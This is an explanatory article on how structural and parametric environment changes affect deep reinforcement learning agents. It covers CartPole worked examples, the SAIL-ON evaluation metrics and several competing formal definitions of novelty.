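# Structural and parametric environment novelties and their effects on deep reinforcement learning agents

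## What happens when an environment changes after an agent has been trained?

Deep reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulation, and adjusts a neural network to increase the numerical rewards it receives. These agents have beaten strong human players at board games and video games and have controlled plasma in fusion experiments. Most of them learned in an environment that behaved the same way throughout training, and their builders expected it to keep behaving that way afterwards.

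A novelty is an unannounced change to the environment after training that the agent's training did not prepare it for. A parametric novelty changes numerical values but keeps the same variables, objects, actions and form of the rules, as when gravity gets stronger or a price goes up. A structural novelty adds, removes or rewires objects, variables, rules, action effects, goals or connections in the layout. For example, a key might stop opening its door. Researchers do not agree on exactly where to draw the line between the two, but a common view is that structural novelties harm performance far more. Testing that view requires first deciding what to measure, because an agent can fail badly at first and then recover, or keep performing well without detecting the change.

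### How an agent learns a task

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

CartPole is a small practice problem in which an agent keeps a pole hinged on a cart upright by pushing the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses as its example a version in which gravity is 9.8, the pole has length 1.0, and each push has a force of 10. The agent fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. The agent observes only the cart's position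 and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gravity and push force affect the transition probabilities but are not observed, so if gravity doubles, the agent still receives the same four quantities and can detect the change only from how they evolve.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, the return being the discounted sum of future rewards:

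$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than the next one counts for about 37% as much. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. The two fit together in what textbooks call a Bellman equation:

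$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

The transition probabilities $P$ appear on the right-hand side, which is why novelties cause problems. If gravity changes, $P$ changes, and so do the correct values of pushing left and pushing right. The agent's learned values stay the same until further learning updates them.

A table could hold those values in a very small problem, but deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate them or to represent the policy directly. For example, a deep Q-network learns to predict $Q$, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the baseline in many novelty experiments, adjusts the policy itself and limits how much each update can change it.

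Both methods are model-free, meaning the agent learns what to do without learning a separate description of how the environment works. A model-based agent also learns an approximation of the transition and reward functions, usually called a world model, and uses it to plan or to practise on simulated experience. After a novelty, a model-based agent can compare its predictions with what happens, and a mismatch can show which part of the model is wrong. But until the model improves, any simulated experience still reflects the old environment. A model-free agent relies mostly on its rewards, and it needs numerous interactions to learn a new policy, as *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) points out.

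### The closed-world assumption

The basic MDP is stationary, meaning that its transition and reward functions do not change over time. Balloch (2024) lists this among the key assumptions of the formalism in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. Langley (2022) argues in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that building agents from very large training sets depends on similar assumptions in practice, namely that the environment will not change in important ways and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate. Together, these two amount to a closed-world assumption that training has already covered every kind of situation that will matter later.

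An agent can depend on an assumption about its environment even if nobody has written it down. A CartPole agent trained only with gravity set to 9.8 does not need to represent gravity at all. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included such unstated assumptions in its definition of novelty. Its call for research proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), covers situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions".

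Many deployed agents cannot correct themselves because engineers commonly treat deployment as test time and switch learning off. The resulting policy is frozen, meaning that it does not update after the novelty appears. A frozen policy that balances a pole can still react to the pole's angle from moment to moment, but the rule it applies to that angle never changes.

Gradual changes between training and deployment, such as sensor drift or shifts over months in the tastes of a recommender system's users, are not novelties of this kind. An engineer can often collect data and retrain while such a change is still small, whereas a sudden novelty leaves the agent with little experience of the new conditions when it most needs it. The boundary is partly a matter of convenience, since one can model drift as a long sequence of small discrete changes, as Balloch notes. Langley (2019), in *Open-World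 Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, adds that the change should be reasonably stable. An agent needs only a momentary correction for a one-second gust of wind, but a constant wind makes it worth learning a new policy.

Ordinary randomness is already part of the MDP. Each CartPole episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, begins with the cart and pole at slightly different random positions and speeds, and Boult and colleagues do not count a different starting position as novel. A change in the transition probabilities is a novelty, such as when a push that always worked during training begins to fail one time in ten. A single bad episode is therefore weak evidence of novelty, because it may be bad luck under the original probabilities.

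Adversarial input is harder to classify. In the classic case, an attacker computes a tiny distortion of a neural network's input, designed to make that particular network fail. Gravity, the cart and the pole stay the same, so this is at most an observation change, a change in how the world looks but not in its rules or dynamics. An attack can also come from an opponent in a game. Balloch describes a strategy researchers found that beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, in 14 of 15 games. The rules of Go had not changed, but the opponent's moves help determine the next state the program faces, and *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) treats such attacks on Go programs as an example of novelty.

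### One trial in the SAIL-ON programme

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme ran from 2019 to 2023 and produced a widely used procedure for measuring how agents respond to novelties. Ten teams designed agents. Six others built test environments, including versions of CartPole, Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and wrote software to generate novelties in them. The programme eventually sorted these novelties into eight types. A firewall between the two groups kept the novelties secret from the agent teams. In earlier research, the people who built an agent had often also chosen the changes to test it on, so they could foresee them. Holder and colleagues concede that the secrecy makes the results harder for peer reviewers to verify, but consider it essential.

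In a CartPole trial, the design team would first train or program its agent on the normal game. The evaluators would prepare a baseline agent, which plays the normal game well but has no way of handling novelty. Both agents then play a series of normal episodes, without knowing how many there will be. *NovPhy* (2023), which applies the procedure to physics puzzles, uses between 1 and 40. At some point the evaluators change the environment without telling the agents, for example by strengthening gravity. The change stays in place for every later episode.

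During the trial the evaluators record the agent's score in each episode and whether it reports a change. The agent may learn as it plays. When the trial ends, the evaluators reset it to its original state, erasing what it learned, and run further trials with the switch at different points. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues tested two agents this way in Angry Birds. They ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties, and every trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones.

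Two formulas summarize the scores. Write $\alpha$ for the agent under test, $\beta$ for the baseline agent, and $P$ for average performance (no longer for transition probabilities). Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the tested agent after the change with the baseline agent before it:

$$\mathrm{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the agent does as well in the changed environment as the baseline agent did in the normal one. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

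$$\mathrm{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}$$

Here 0.5 means they do equally well. The evaluators compute both measures over all the episodes after the change and again over the first 10% of them. They also compute PTI over the last 10%.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the score in CartPole is the number of steps the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The baseline agent scores 200 before the change and 50 in each of the 100 episodes after it. An adaptive agent averages 40 over the first ten changed episodes, 180 over the last ten, and 140 overall. A robust agent that learns nothing new scores 120 in all 100.

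| Measure (invented example) | Adaptive agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| NRP, first 10 episodes | 40/200 = 0.20 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| NRP, all 100 episodes | 140/200 = 0.70 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| PTI, first 10 episodes | 40/90 = 0.44 | 120/170 = 0.71 |
| PTI, all 100 episodes | 140/190 = 0.74 | 120/170 = 0.71 |
| PTI, last 10 episodes | 180/230 = 0.78 | 120/170 = 0.71 |

The adaptive agent performs better than the robust agent over the whole trial, but if the trial had stopped after ten episodes, the robust agent would have looked three times as good.

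Published NRP values can't always be compared directly, because the name covers two different formulas. Pinto and colleagues divide the agent's later score by the sum of that score and the baseline agent's earlier score. A result of 0.5 therefore means a full return to normal on their scale, but only half of normal on the one above.

They also show why NRP is misleading on its own. Some novelties make the task easier or harder for any agent, so a low NRP may reflect the new environment more than the agent's response to it. Under one of their harder Angry Birds novelties, an agent did far better than the baseline over the last ten levels, scoring 0.74 on a measure with the same form as PTI, even though its NRP of 0.12 on their scale looked like a collapse. Its scores at the end of the trial were about the same as just after the change, so it had not improved in between.

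### Immediate drop, recovery and robustness

The immediate drop is the performance an agent loses when the novelty appears, before any new learning. Recovery is how much it regains afterwards and how much new experience that takes. A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a worse recovery. In the invented example, the adaptive agent starts far lower and finishes higher, so which agent the change hurt more depends on when performance is measured.

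SAIL-ON's early scores only approximate the immediate drop, since an agent that learns quickly may already have recovered somewhat within the first 10% of episodes. A cleaner method is to freeze the policy and test it in the changed environment. Balloch does this with a measure called resilience, the difference between the agent's best performance before the novelty and its performance afterwards without adaptation. Separate measures record the level at which performance settles and the number of interactions the agent needs to get there. *NovGrid* (2022), which introduced the grid-world test environment that Balloch's dissertation builds on, instead defines resilience as the trained agent's margin over an agent that acts at random. A high value is therefore good in *NovGrid* but means a large loss in the dissertation.

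Whether an agent recovers also depends on how long it has to relearn. In a *NovGrid* demonstration, a PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, and then had another 500,000 steps to relearn after a different key was made to open a door. A SAIL-ON agent in Angry Birds had 100 levels. An agent that fails to recover in the shorter test might well recover in the longer one. Long practice may not be possible outside a simulator. Langley considers reinforcement learning impractical for physical settings without a simulation because it needs millions of repeated runs.

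An agent can also do well without needing to recover, because its performance never drops. Boult and colleagues built a CartPole agent that simulates each possible push one step ahead and picks the better one. It is not a deep reinforcement learning agent, and its internal parameters never change. When they altered gravity or the force of the push, the agent went on simulating the old values, yet within reasonable limits its performance did not suffer. The task itself set those limits, since no agent could counter gravity with a very weak push, and a very strong one immediately threw the pole past the permitted angle. Within them, the agent could still choose the right direction to push even though it mispredicted how far the pole would move.

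Some agents in SAIL-ON's evaluations were also robust to novelty. Holder and colleagues attribute this to methods that happened not to depend on the novelty's details, and they conclude that how well an agent reacts does not depend directly on how accurately it detects the novelty. They also found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Musliner and colleagues reached a similar view from designing their agent, noting that some random behaviour would have got it past certain obstructive novelties without it detecting them or responding to them specifically.

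Detecting a change may still help with adapting to it. In all but one scenario in *NovPhy*, human players' adaptation was related to whether they had detected the change, and in several of those scenarios, players who took longer to notice it tended to adapt less well. These are correlations, and sharper players may simply be better at both detecting changes and adapting to them.

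## How can novelty be defined formally?

An evaluator must define novelty before scoring whether an agent has detected it. Suppose gravity doubles in CartPole. The pole falls differently, but a good agent may lose no points, and an agent trained under many strengths of gravity may have already experienced this one. Formal definitions classify such cases differently because some compare the changed environment with everything the agent has experienced, some with what the agent knows, and others with the original environment.

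### World, observation and agent

*Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, the 2021 version of the framework by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, describes a task on three levels. World space contains the full state of the world, $w$. In CartPole, $w$ includes gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the force of a push, any steady sideways force on the cart, and the positions and velocities of the cart and pole.

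The observation space contains what the agent receives. The perceptual operator, $\mathcal{P}$, is a function that turns a world state into an observation, $x = \mathcal{P}(w)$. In CartPole, it keeps the four quantities that the agent observes and discards the rest.

Agent space contains the agent's internal states. At each step the agent combines its latest observation with its previous internal state to produce a new internal state and an action. An agent may reserve some internal states to flag a situation as novel, but many agents have no such states.

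The framework also requires a record, $E_t$, of every world state the agent has been through up to time $t$. Unlike the agent's memory, this record includes things the agent never perceived or has forgotten, so only an oracle, an imagined observer with access to the true state of the world, could keep it.

Dissimilarity functions measure how different two worlds are for the purposes of a task. One function, $\mathcal{D}_w$, compares full world states, and another, $\mathcal{D}_o$, compares what an agent could observe. The obvious choice would be the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, but in CartPole the answer would then depend on whether someone had measured the pole in metres or centimetres. It would also treat two starting positions in the same world as different worlds. Boult and colleagues instead put both worlds into the same observed situation, apply the same push, and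 compare what happens next:

$$\mathcal{D}_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F_w(\check{x}_t, a^*_t) - F_{\check{w}}(\check{x}_t, a^*_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

Let $w$ be the original world and $\check{w}$ the changed one. The function $F_w(x, a) = \mathcal{P}(T(M(w, x), a))$ gives the observation that follows in world $w$ when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$. $M$ sets the cart and pole to situation $x$ without changing hidden quantities such as gravity, $T$ computes the next state, and $\mathcal{P}$ turns that state into an observation. In the main formula, $\check{x}_t$ is the situation at time $t$ in the changed world, and $a^*_t$ is the push that an optimal agent for the original world would choose. The formula averages over the situations that this agent meets in the changed world. The result is the squared prediction error of an agent with a perfect model of the original world.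 World dissimilarity uses the same formula without $\mathcal{P}$.

In the standard CartPole equations, if the cart is at rest and the pole is exactly upright, a push of 10 leaves the pole turning at 0.29 radians per second after one step, and a push of 20 leaves it turning at 0.59. Doubling gravity makes no difference from that position, because gravity does not tip a perfectly upright pole. When the pole leans by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, doubling gravity changes its turning speed after one step by only 0.016 radians per second. A single comparison could therefore miss a change in gravity, which is one reason to average over many situations.

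Regret functions measure what a choice costs. For an action $a_t$ taken after observing $x_t$, observation regret is

$$\mathcal{R}_o(x_t, a_t) = \ell(x_t, a_t) - \ell(x_t, a^*_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $a^*_t$ is now the best action available. In CartPole the loss is 1 if the pole or cart goes past its limit and 0 otherwise. If a push to the left would save the pole and the agent pushes right, its regret is 1. If a steady sideways force is stronger than any push the agent can make, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The loss is then 1 for either push, and the regret is 0. Regret thus separates a mistake from an impossible task, which a raw score does not.

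World regret makes the same comparison using the full state of the world. The two regrets are equal in ordinary CartPole because nothing hidden interacts with the cart or pole. They could differ if an invisible pendulum hung above the pole and sometimes hit it, because an oracle could avoid the pendulum but the agent couldn't see it. There is also a regret for the particular agent, which can be higher than observation regret if the agent uses its observations poorly.

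### Changes that go unseen and changes that do no harm

With these functions in place, a changed world $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in the agent's record of experience:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} \mathcal{D}_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

The threshold $\delta_w$ depends on the task and on what its users care about. An observation novelty meets the same condition with $\mathcal{D}_o$ and its own threshold, $\delta_o$. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any of its internal states, or matches it to one reserved for novelty. No agent novelty occurs, therefore, when the agent confidently mistakes a new situation for a familiar one.

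Doubled gravity can be an observation novelty because the comparison includes how one observation follows from another. A change in probabilities can also be a world novelty, even if no new object appears.

Boult and colleagues combine these conditions with regret to name further kinds of novelty. The CartPole examples below follow or extend theirs.

| Kind | Condition | CartPole example |
|---|---|---|
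| Unanimous | World, observation and agent novelty all occur | The push gets stronger and the agent flags a change |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | The push gets stronger and the agent plays on without flagging it |
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | A hidden second cart, which never affects the first, gets a longer pole |
| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | Nothing has changed, but the agent flags a change |
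| Managed | World novelty with almost no regret | The push gets stronger and the agent still balances the pole |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ greatly | Evaluators deduct points for failing to report the hidden cart's new pole |

One change can be several of these kinds of novelty at once. For example, a moderately stronger push visibly changes how the pole moves but does not harm a near-optimal agent, so it is managed. It is also unanimous if the agent flags it and ignored if the agent does not.

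Changes that matter but cannot be seen are harder to construct in CartPole, because the score depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, both of which the agent observes. A hidden change that affects the score must therefore eventually show up in the observations. The hidden cart matters only when the evaluators make the score depend on it. The invisible pendulum is a borderline case. Its blows visibly move the pole, but if they are rare, their average effect could stay below the threshold $\delta_o$.

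Boult and colleagues predict that novelties will be harder to handle when the world and observation measures show different amounts of change. They advise evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring, because an agent should not lose points over something it could not have known.

Because the framework is general, someone has to choose the functions and thresholds for each task, and each set of choices gives a different theory of novelty. Boult and colleagues develop the framework in a 2024 book with separate chapters for two-dimensional CartPole, three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly.

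The definitions are also implicit, which means they can be used to check whether a given change is novel but not to generate changes. Similarly, the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ can be used to check whether a point is on a circle, but it doesn't list the points. Boult and colleagues prefer implicit definitions because they believe any theory that generates novelties must be incomplete.

The main limitation of dissimilarity for comparing structural and parametric novelties is that it is a single number, so a much stronger push and a new wall could produce the same value. The CartPole formula also assumes that both worlds have the same observations and actions, so adding a third action would require a new formula.

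### Novelty as what an agent cannot work out

In *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues at Tufts University (2021) argue that novelty depends on what an agent knows and is not a property of things in the world. They define something as novel to an agent if the agent can neither recall it nor derive it from its existing knowledge. An object the agent has never encountered may therefore not be novel if the agent can derive it by combining familiar ideas. Anything the agent could derive in principle but not in practice still counts as novel.

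In CartPole, an agent that knows the equations of motion could work out how the pole would fall if gravity were 20, even if it had only played at 9.8. The same change in gravity is a bigger departure from what an agent with only a trained policy knows, because that agent could not work out the result.

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, a method that combines planning with reinforcement learning, give a more concrete definition. Their agent begins with a symbolic description of its environment, $\Sigma = \langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O} \rangle$. This contains the entities it knows about, the predicates that describe them (such as whether the agent is holding something), the possible states, and the operators, which are actions with known preconditions and effects. A novelty is a second tuple,

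$$\mathcal{N} = \langle \mathcal{E}', \mathcal{F}', \mathcal{S}', \mathcal{O}' \rangle$$

whose entities, predicates, states and operators are all new to the agent. For entities, for example, $\mathcal{E}' \cap \mathcal{E} = \emptyset$. In their running example, the agent lives in a grid world based on Minecraft and has to collect rubber to make a pogo stick. A new kind of tree, the rubber tree, appears, along with a new action for placing a tap next to it. The agent's old method of extracting rubber now fails unless it places the tap first. Goel and colleagues call such a failure an execution impasse, and they assume that every novelty causes one.

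This definition works well when a change introduces something new. Doubled gravity in CartPole does not fit easily, because it adds no entity, predicate or operator unless the agent's description includes gravity. Some structural novelties are also hard to fit. If a key stops opening its door, the key, the door and the unlocking action all existed before, so the change fits only if the altered action counts as a new operator. Experiments based on this definition will tend to contain structural novelties, all of which will, by assumption, cause trouble.

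A later definition from the same group is broader. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, write $\mathcal{K}$ for everything an agent knows and $\nu$ for a representation of some aspect of the environment. That aspect is novel if

$$\mathcal{K} \nvdash \nu$$

which means that the agent cannot infer $\nu$ from what it knows. They point out that a mass spectrometer may be novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it.

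They then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans. Suppose a supplier of materials appears in the pogo-stick world. If the supplier is now the only source of a vital ingredient, the novelty is prohibitive, because every plan the agent can derive will fail, while a plan that includes the supplier would work. If the supplier offers a shorter route to a pogo stick, the novelty is beneficial. If knowing about the supplier makes no plan shorter, the novelty is a nuisance, a term Boult uses differently. An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's skills fail, which matters only if the agent's plan uses that skill.

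These categories suit agents that make explicit plans. A typical deep reinforcement learning agent has no list of facts from which to derive anything. Goel and colleagues allow a neural network's weights to count as knowledge and running the network to count as inference. However, a network gives some output for almost any input it can accept, so it is hard to tell when it has failed to derive something.

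### Novelty as a change to the environment's description

In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) define novelty without mentioning an agent's experience or knowledge. They describe environments in T-SAL, a formal language they based on languages for automated planning.

A T-SAL environment has two parts. The domain, $d$, sets out the types of object, the quantities that describe them, and the actions, events and continuous processes that change those quantities. The scenario generator, $sg$, sets up each episode by choosing the objects and their starting values, and it also contains the formula for scoring performance. A transformation $t$ edits this description and produces a new environment:

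$$\mathrm{apply}(t, d, sg) = \langle d', sg' \rangle$$

Larger changes are sequences of transformations applied one after another.

R-transformations edit the domain, and so change the environment's dynamics. Molineaux and colleagues define 30 of them. All but two add or remove something, such as an action, a precondition or an event. The two exceptions change an event's probability or its frequency. One of their CartPole examples limits how much the agent can push. In simplified notation, its R-transformations are:

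```
AddFunction(push-budget)
AddPrecondition(push: push-budget > force)
AddActionEffect(push: reduce push-budget by force)
```

The first line creates a new quantity, the agent's budget. The second allows a push only if the budget exceeds the push's force, and the third subtracts that force from the budget. A further transformation, to the scenario generator, sets the starting budget at 100. If each push has a force of 1, the agent can make 99 pushes before the budget no longer exceeds the force.

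T-transformations edit the scenario generator. Molineaux and colleagues use an expanded version of CartPole in which blocks also move around, and one of their examples doubles the blocks' starting speeds:

```
Original:  block-velocity is 1 or -1, chosen at random
New:       AddFluentGenerator(block-velocity: 2 or -2, chosen at random)
```

A fluent is a quantity whose value can differ between states. The new generator replaces the old one because both set the same quantity. The dynamics do not change, so a block moving at speed 2 obeys the same rules as before. Replacing the scoring formula is also a T-transformation. In another example, the agent scores by lasting as long as possible without winning or losing, instead of by keeping its poles upright.

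The distinction between R-transformations and T-transformations does not match the one between structural and parametric novelties. A T-transformation can introduce a new group of objects or a new goal, while some R-transformations only change a probability. Whether a change counts as an R- or T-transformation can also be arbitrary, as with the push force in CartPole. In the T-SAL version, the scenario generator supplies the force's value, so doubling it is a T-transformation even though every push now has twice the effect. If the designers had written the value directly into the push action, doubling it would have required R-transformations.

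Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge this problem, reporting that choices about how to describe an environment have sometimes changed a novelty's category. An agent that has learned its own description might also classify a change differently from a human observer. An earlier framework by Molineaux and Dannenhauer compared only the original and final environments, without specifying the steps between them. This left less room for ambiguity, but the framework was harder to verify and did not match the categories that people find intuitive.

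T-SAL also cannot state which parts of the environment an agent can observe, so it cannot describe observation changes, such as a robot losing its GPS signal. Boult's framework can describe them through the perceptual operator. However, a T-SAL description specifies exactly what changed, which a dissimilarity score does not.

### Should the definition depend on the agent?

Molineaux and colleagues accept that agent-relative definitions are useful for judging how prepared an agent is, but object that they make agents hard to compare. If novelty depends on experience, two agents face the same novelty only if they have had the same experiences. A transformation is the same for every agent, and researchers can reproduce it exactly elsewhere or generate new ones at random. Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues observe in *Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* that in many existing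 test environments, any change requires procedures written specially for that environment.

The Tufts researchers reply that a test can be unfair even when both agents face the same change. In *NovelGym* (2024), Goel, Wei and colleagues consider a grid world whose layout is suddenly flipped. The flip is a novelty for an agent that relies on the old layout, but it may not be for an agent that navigates with a sensor measuring the distance to nearby objects. If the agent with the sensor does better, the result may reveal little about its ability to cope with novelty, because it may not have met any. Goel and colleagues therefore want researchers to control for differences in what agents know and perceive.

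The same problem arises with numerical parameters. Suppose one CartPole agent trained only at a gravity of 9.8, another trained at values from 5 to 20, and evaluators then apply the same transformation to both by setting gravity to 15. If the second agent does better, an engineer has good reason to choose it. But the result shows how well its training covered the change, and gives no evidence that it can handle conditions outside its training.

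In practice, the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. NovelGym itself describes changes as transformations of an environment $E$ into another, $E'$, which can alter the layout, entities, crafting recipes, actions, dynamics or costs. It leaves open whether a transformation is novel for a particular agent. Kildebeck, who helped write the environment-based framework, also co-authored the Tufts group's paper on cognitive architecture.

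A convincing comparison of structural and parametric novelties needs to specify exactly what changed and the range of conditions on which each agent trained. Without the training range, a parametric change might look mild only because the agent's training already covered it.

The definitions also differ on when a novelty stops being novel. If an agent with a frozen policy is playing its thousandth episode under doubled gravity, Boult and colleagues would no longer count the doubled gravity as a world novelty, because it has been in the record of experience since the first changed episode. Muhammad and colleagues would count it as novel until the agent remembers it or learns enough to derive it. Molineaux and colleagues treat novelty as a difference between two environments, so the number of episodes is irrelevant. The SAIL-ON trials fit that last view best, since they score every episode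 after the switch as a test of the same novelty.

Some researchers include harm in their definition of the problem. Langley frames open-world learning around sudden changes that degrade performance, and Holder and colleagues define open-world AI similarly. This makes sense if the aim is to design agents that recover, since an agent has nothing to recover from unless its performance drops. But it would distort a comparison of structural and parametric changes. If parametric changes are often harmless, excluding the harmless ones would make parametric changes seem more damaging than they usually are. For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose the changes before they know how much each one harms performance.

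### Novelty as a causal intervention

Clary (2023), in *Assessing Learned Representations under Open-World Novelty*, proposes treating a novelty as an intervention on a causal model. A causal model specifies which variables determine which others, and a relational causal model also includes objects and the relations between them. An intervention replaces one part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged. The proposal covers any novelty that amounts to replacing a value or a set in the causal model of the original world. For example, doubling gravity in CartPole replaces a value, and adding a third action replaces the set of actions.

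Clary's proposal is environment-based. Clary notes that Boult and colleagues focus on how a novelty affects the agent, and wants to formalize the change itself. Like Molineaux and Dannenhauer, Clary describes that change as a transformation, but a causal model also indicates which parts of an agent's old knowledge should still hold. In CartPole, doubling gravity from 9.8 makes a leaning pole fall faster but does not change how much a push adds to the pole's turning speed. An agent that had learned the effect of a push separately from the effect of gravity could keep using what it had learned about pushes.

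Clary wants to establish when answers to causal questions, estimated from data about the old world, remain correct in the new one. Causal inference from observations usually requires two conditions. Positivity means that the data include examples of every circumstance the question is about. Exchangeability means that the groups under comparison would have had similar outcomes if they had received the same treatment. Clary proposes to adapt these conditions to environments made up of objects and relations.

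This was a plan for a dissertation, and Clary had produced a preliminary taxonomy of novelties, outlines of proofs and some early work with Toybox, a simulator that lets researchers intervene directly in Atari games. The approach also depends on having a causal model of the original world. The equations of motion supply one for CartPole, but for an agent that learns a game from screen images, someone would first have to choose the variables, which Clary acknowledges is difficult in general.

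## What separates a structural novelty from a parametric one?

Doubling gravity in CartPole changes one number in the equations of motion, which makes it a parametric novelty. Adding loose blocks that can hit the pole is a structural novelty, because ordinary CartPole has no equations for blocks. Many changes are harder to classify, and most published taxonomies of novelty use some other criterion.

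### A family of environments

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to model tasks in which a fixed background factor affects how events unfold. Age, for example, influences how a diabetic patient's blood sugar varies over time, but it stays the same throughout a measurement. They called the background factor a context, $c$, and defined a contextual MDP as a function that assigns an MDP to each context:

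$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, P^c, R^c, \rho^c)$$

The states $S$ and actions $A$ are the same in every context, but the transition probabilities, rewards and starting-state distribution $\rho$ can differ. In the closely related hidden-parameter MDP, the agent cannot observe the background factor. Fixing that factor at one value gives an ordinary MDP, as *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes explicit in its definition. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) built a library of test environments whose contexts include friction, gravity and object mass.

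A context can be any label at all, including the serial number of a video-game level, so contextual MDPs do not by themselves separate the two kinds of novelty. To do that, the context has to be a vector of numbers, $\theta$, and the formulas that turn the vector into probabilities and rewards have to stay fixed. The result is a family of MDPs:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{M_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}, \qquad M_\theta = (S, A, P_\theta, R_\theta, \rho_\theta, \gamma)$$

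Here $\Theta$ is the set of values the vector can take. Suppose an agent trains in $M_{\theta_0}$. A parametric novelty changes the vector from $\theta_0$ to another value $\theta_1$ in $\Theta$, so the new environment is still in the family. A structural novelty produces an environment $M'$ outside the family, so no choice of $\theta$ reproduces it.

Agents often train on a range of parameter values, $\Theta_{\text{train}}$, instead of a single one. If $\theta_1$ falls inside that range, training has prepared the agent for it, so the change is not a novelty. A parametric novelty therefore moves the parameter vector outside the training range but keeps the environment in the same family.

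Observation changes need separate treatment because they don't change $P$ or $R$. Some versions of the formalism let the context control observations too. For example, *Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) makes transitions, observations and rewards all depend on one hidden variable.

### Pairs of examples

In CartPole the vector has five entries: gravity $g$, the mass of the cart $m_c$, the mass of the pole $m_p$, half the pole's length $\ell$, and the force of a push $F$. The standard simulator computes the pole's angular acceleration from its angle $\varphi$ and angular velocity $\omega$:

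$$\dot\omega = \frac{g\sin\varphi - \cos\varphi\,\dfrac{F + m_p\,\ell\,\omega^2\sin\varphi}{m_c + m_p}}{\ell\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m_p\cos^2\varphi}{m_c + m_p}\right)}$$

$F$ is positive for a push to the right and negative for a push to the left. Doubling the pole's length doubles $\ell$, but the formula keeps the same terms. If the pole starts upright and at rest, it now turns at 0.15 radians per second one step after a push of 10, half the speed of the normal pole. An agent could work this out using the old formula with a new value for $\ell$.

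Adding moving blocks to CartPole, as in the expanded version that Molineaux and colleagues use, is a structural novelty because no values of the original five parameters can produce a block. Each block has a position and a velocity, and the simulator needs a rule for what happens when a block hits something. Once the environment includes blocks, their speed becomes another parameter, so doubling it is a parametric novelty.

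*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator that the SAIL-ON programme used. Raising the rent on Boardwalk, the most expensive property, is parametric because whoever lands there still pays the owner by the same rule. Another GNOME novelty stretches a tax square over five consecutive slots, so a player can pay the $200 tax several times in one trip round the board. This change is structural because it adds new positions to the board.

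The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is structural or parametric. In Monopoly, Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two properties of their colour, and a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, a colour no other property has, its owner can start building at once, and so can the owner of Park Place. This edit is structural because it changes which properties belong together, even though it touches only one attribute of one property. If both properties turn lime green, they still form a pair, and only the board's appearance changes. Kejriwal and Thomas note that an agent with no ability to adapt could play that version without trouble, provided its software accepts the new colour.

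Suppose that a command to move forward in a grid world fails with probability $p$ and leaves the agent where it was. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3 is a parametric novelty. *NovGrid* describes a structural novelty in which a door that used to open with one key now needs two keys at the same time. The condition for opening the door has changed, and the agent must fetch an extra key.

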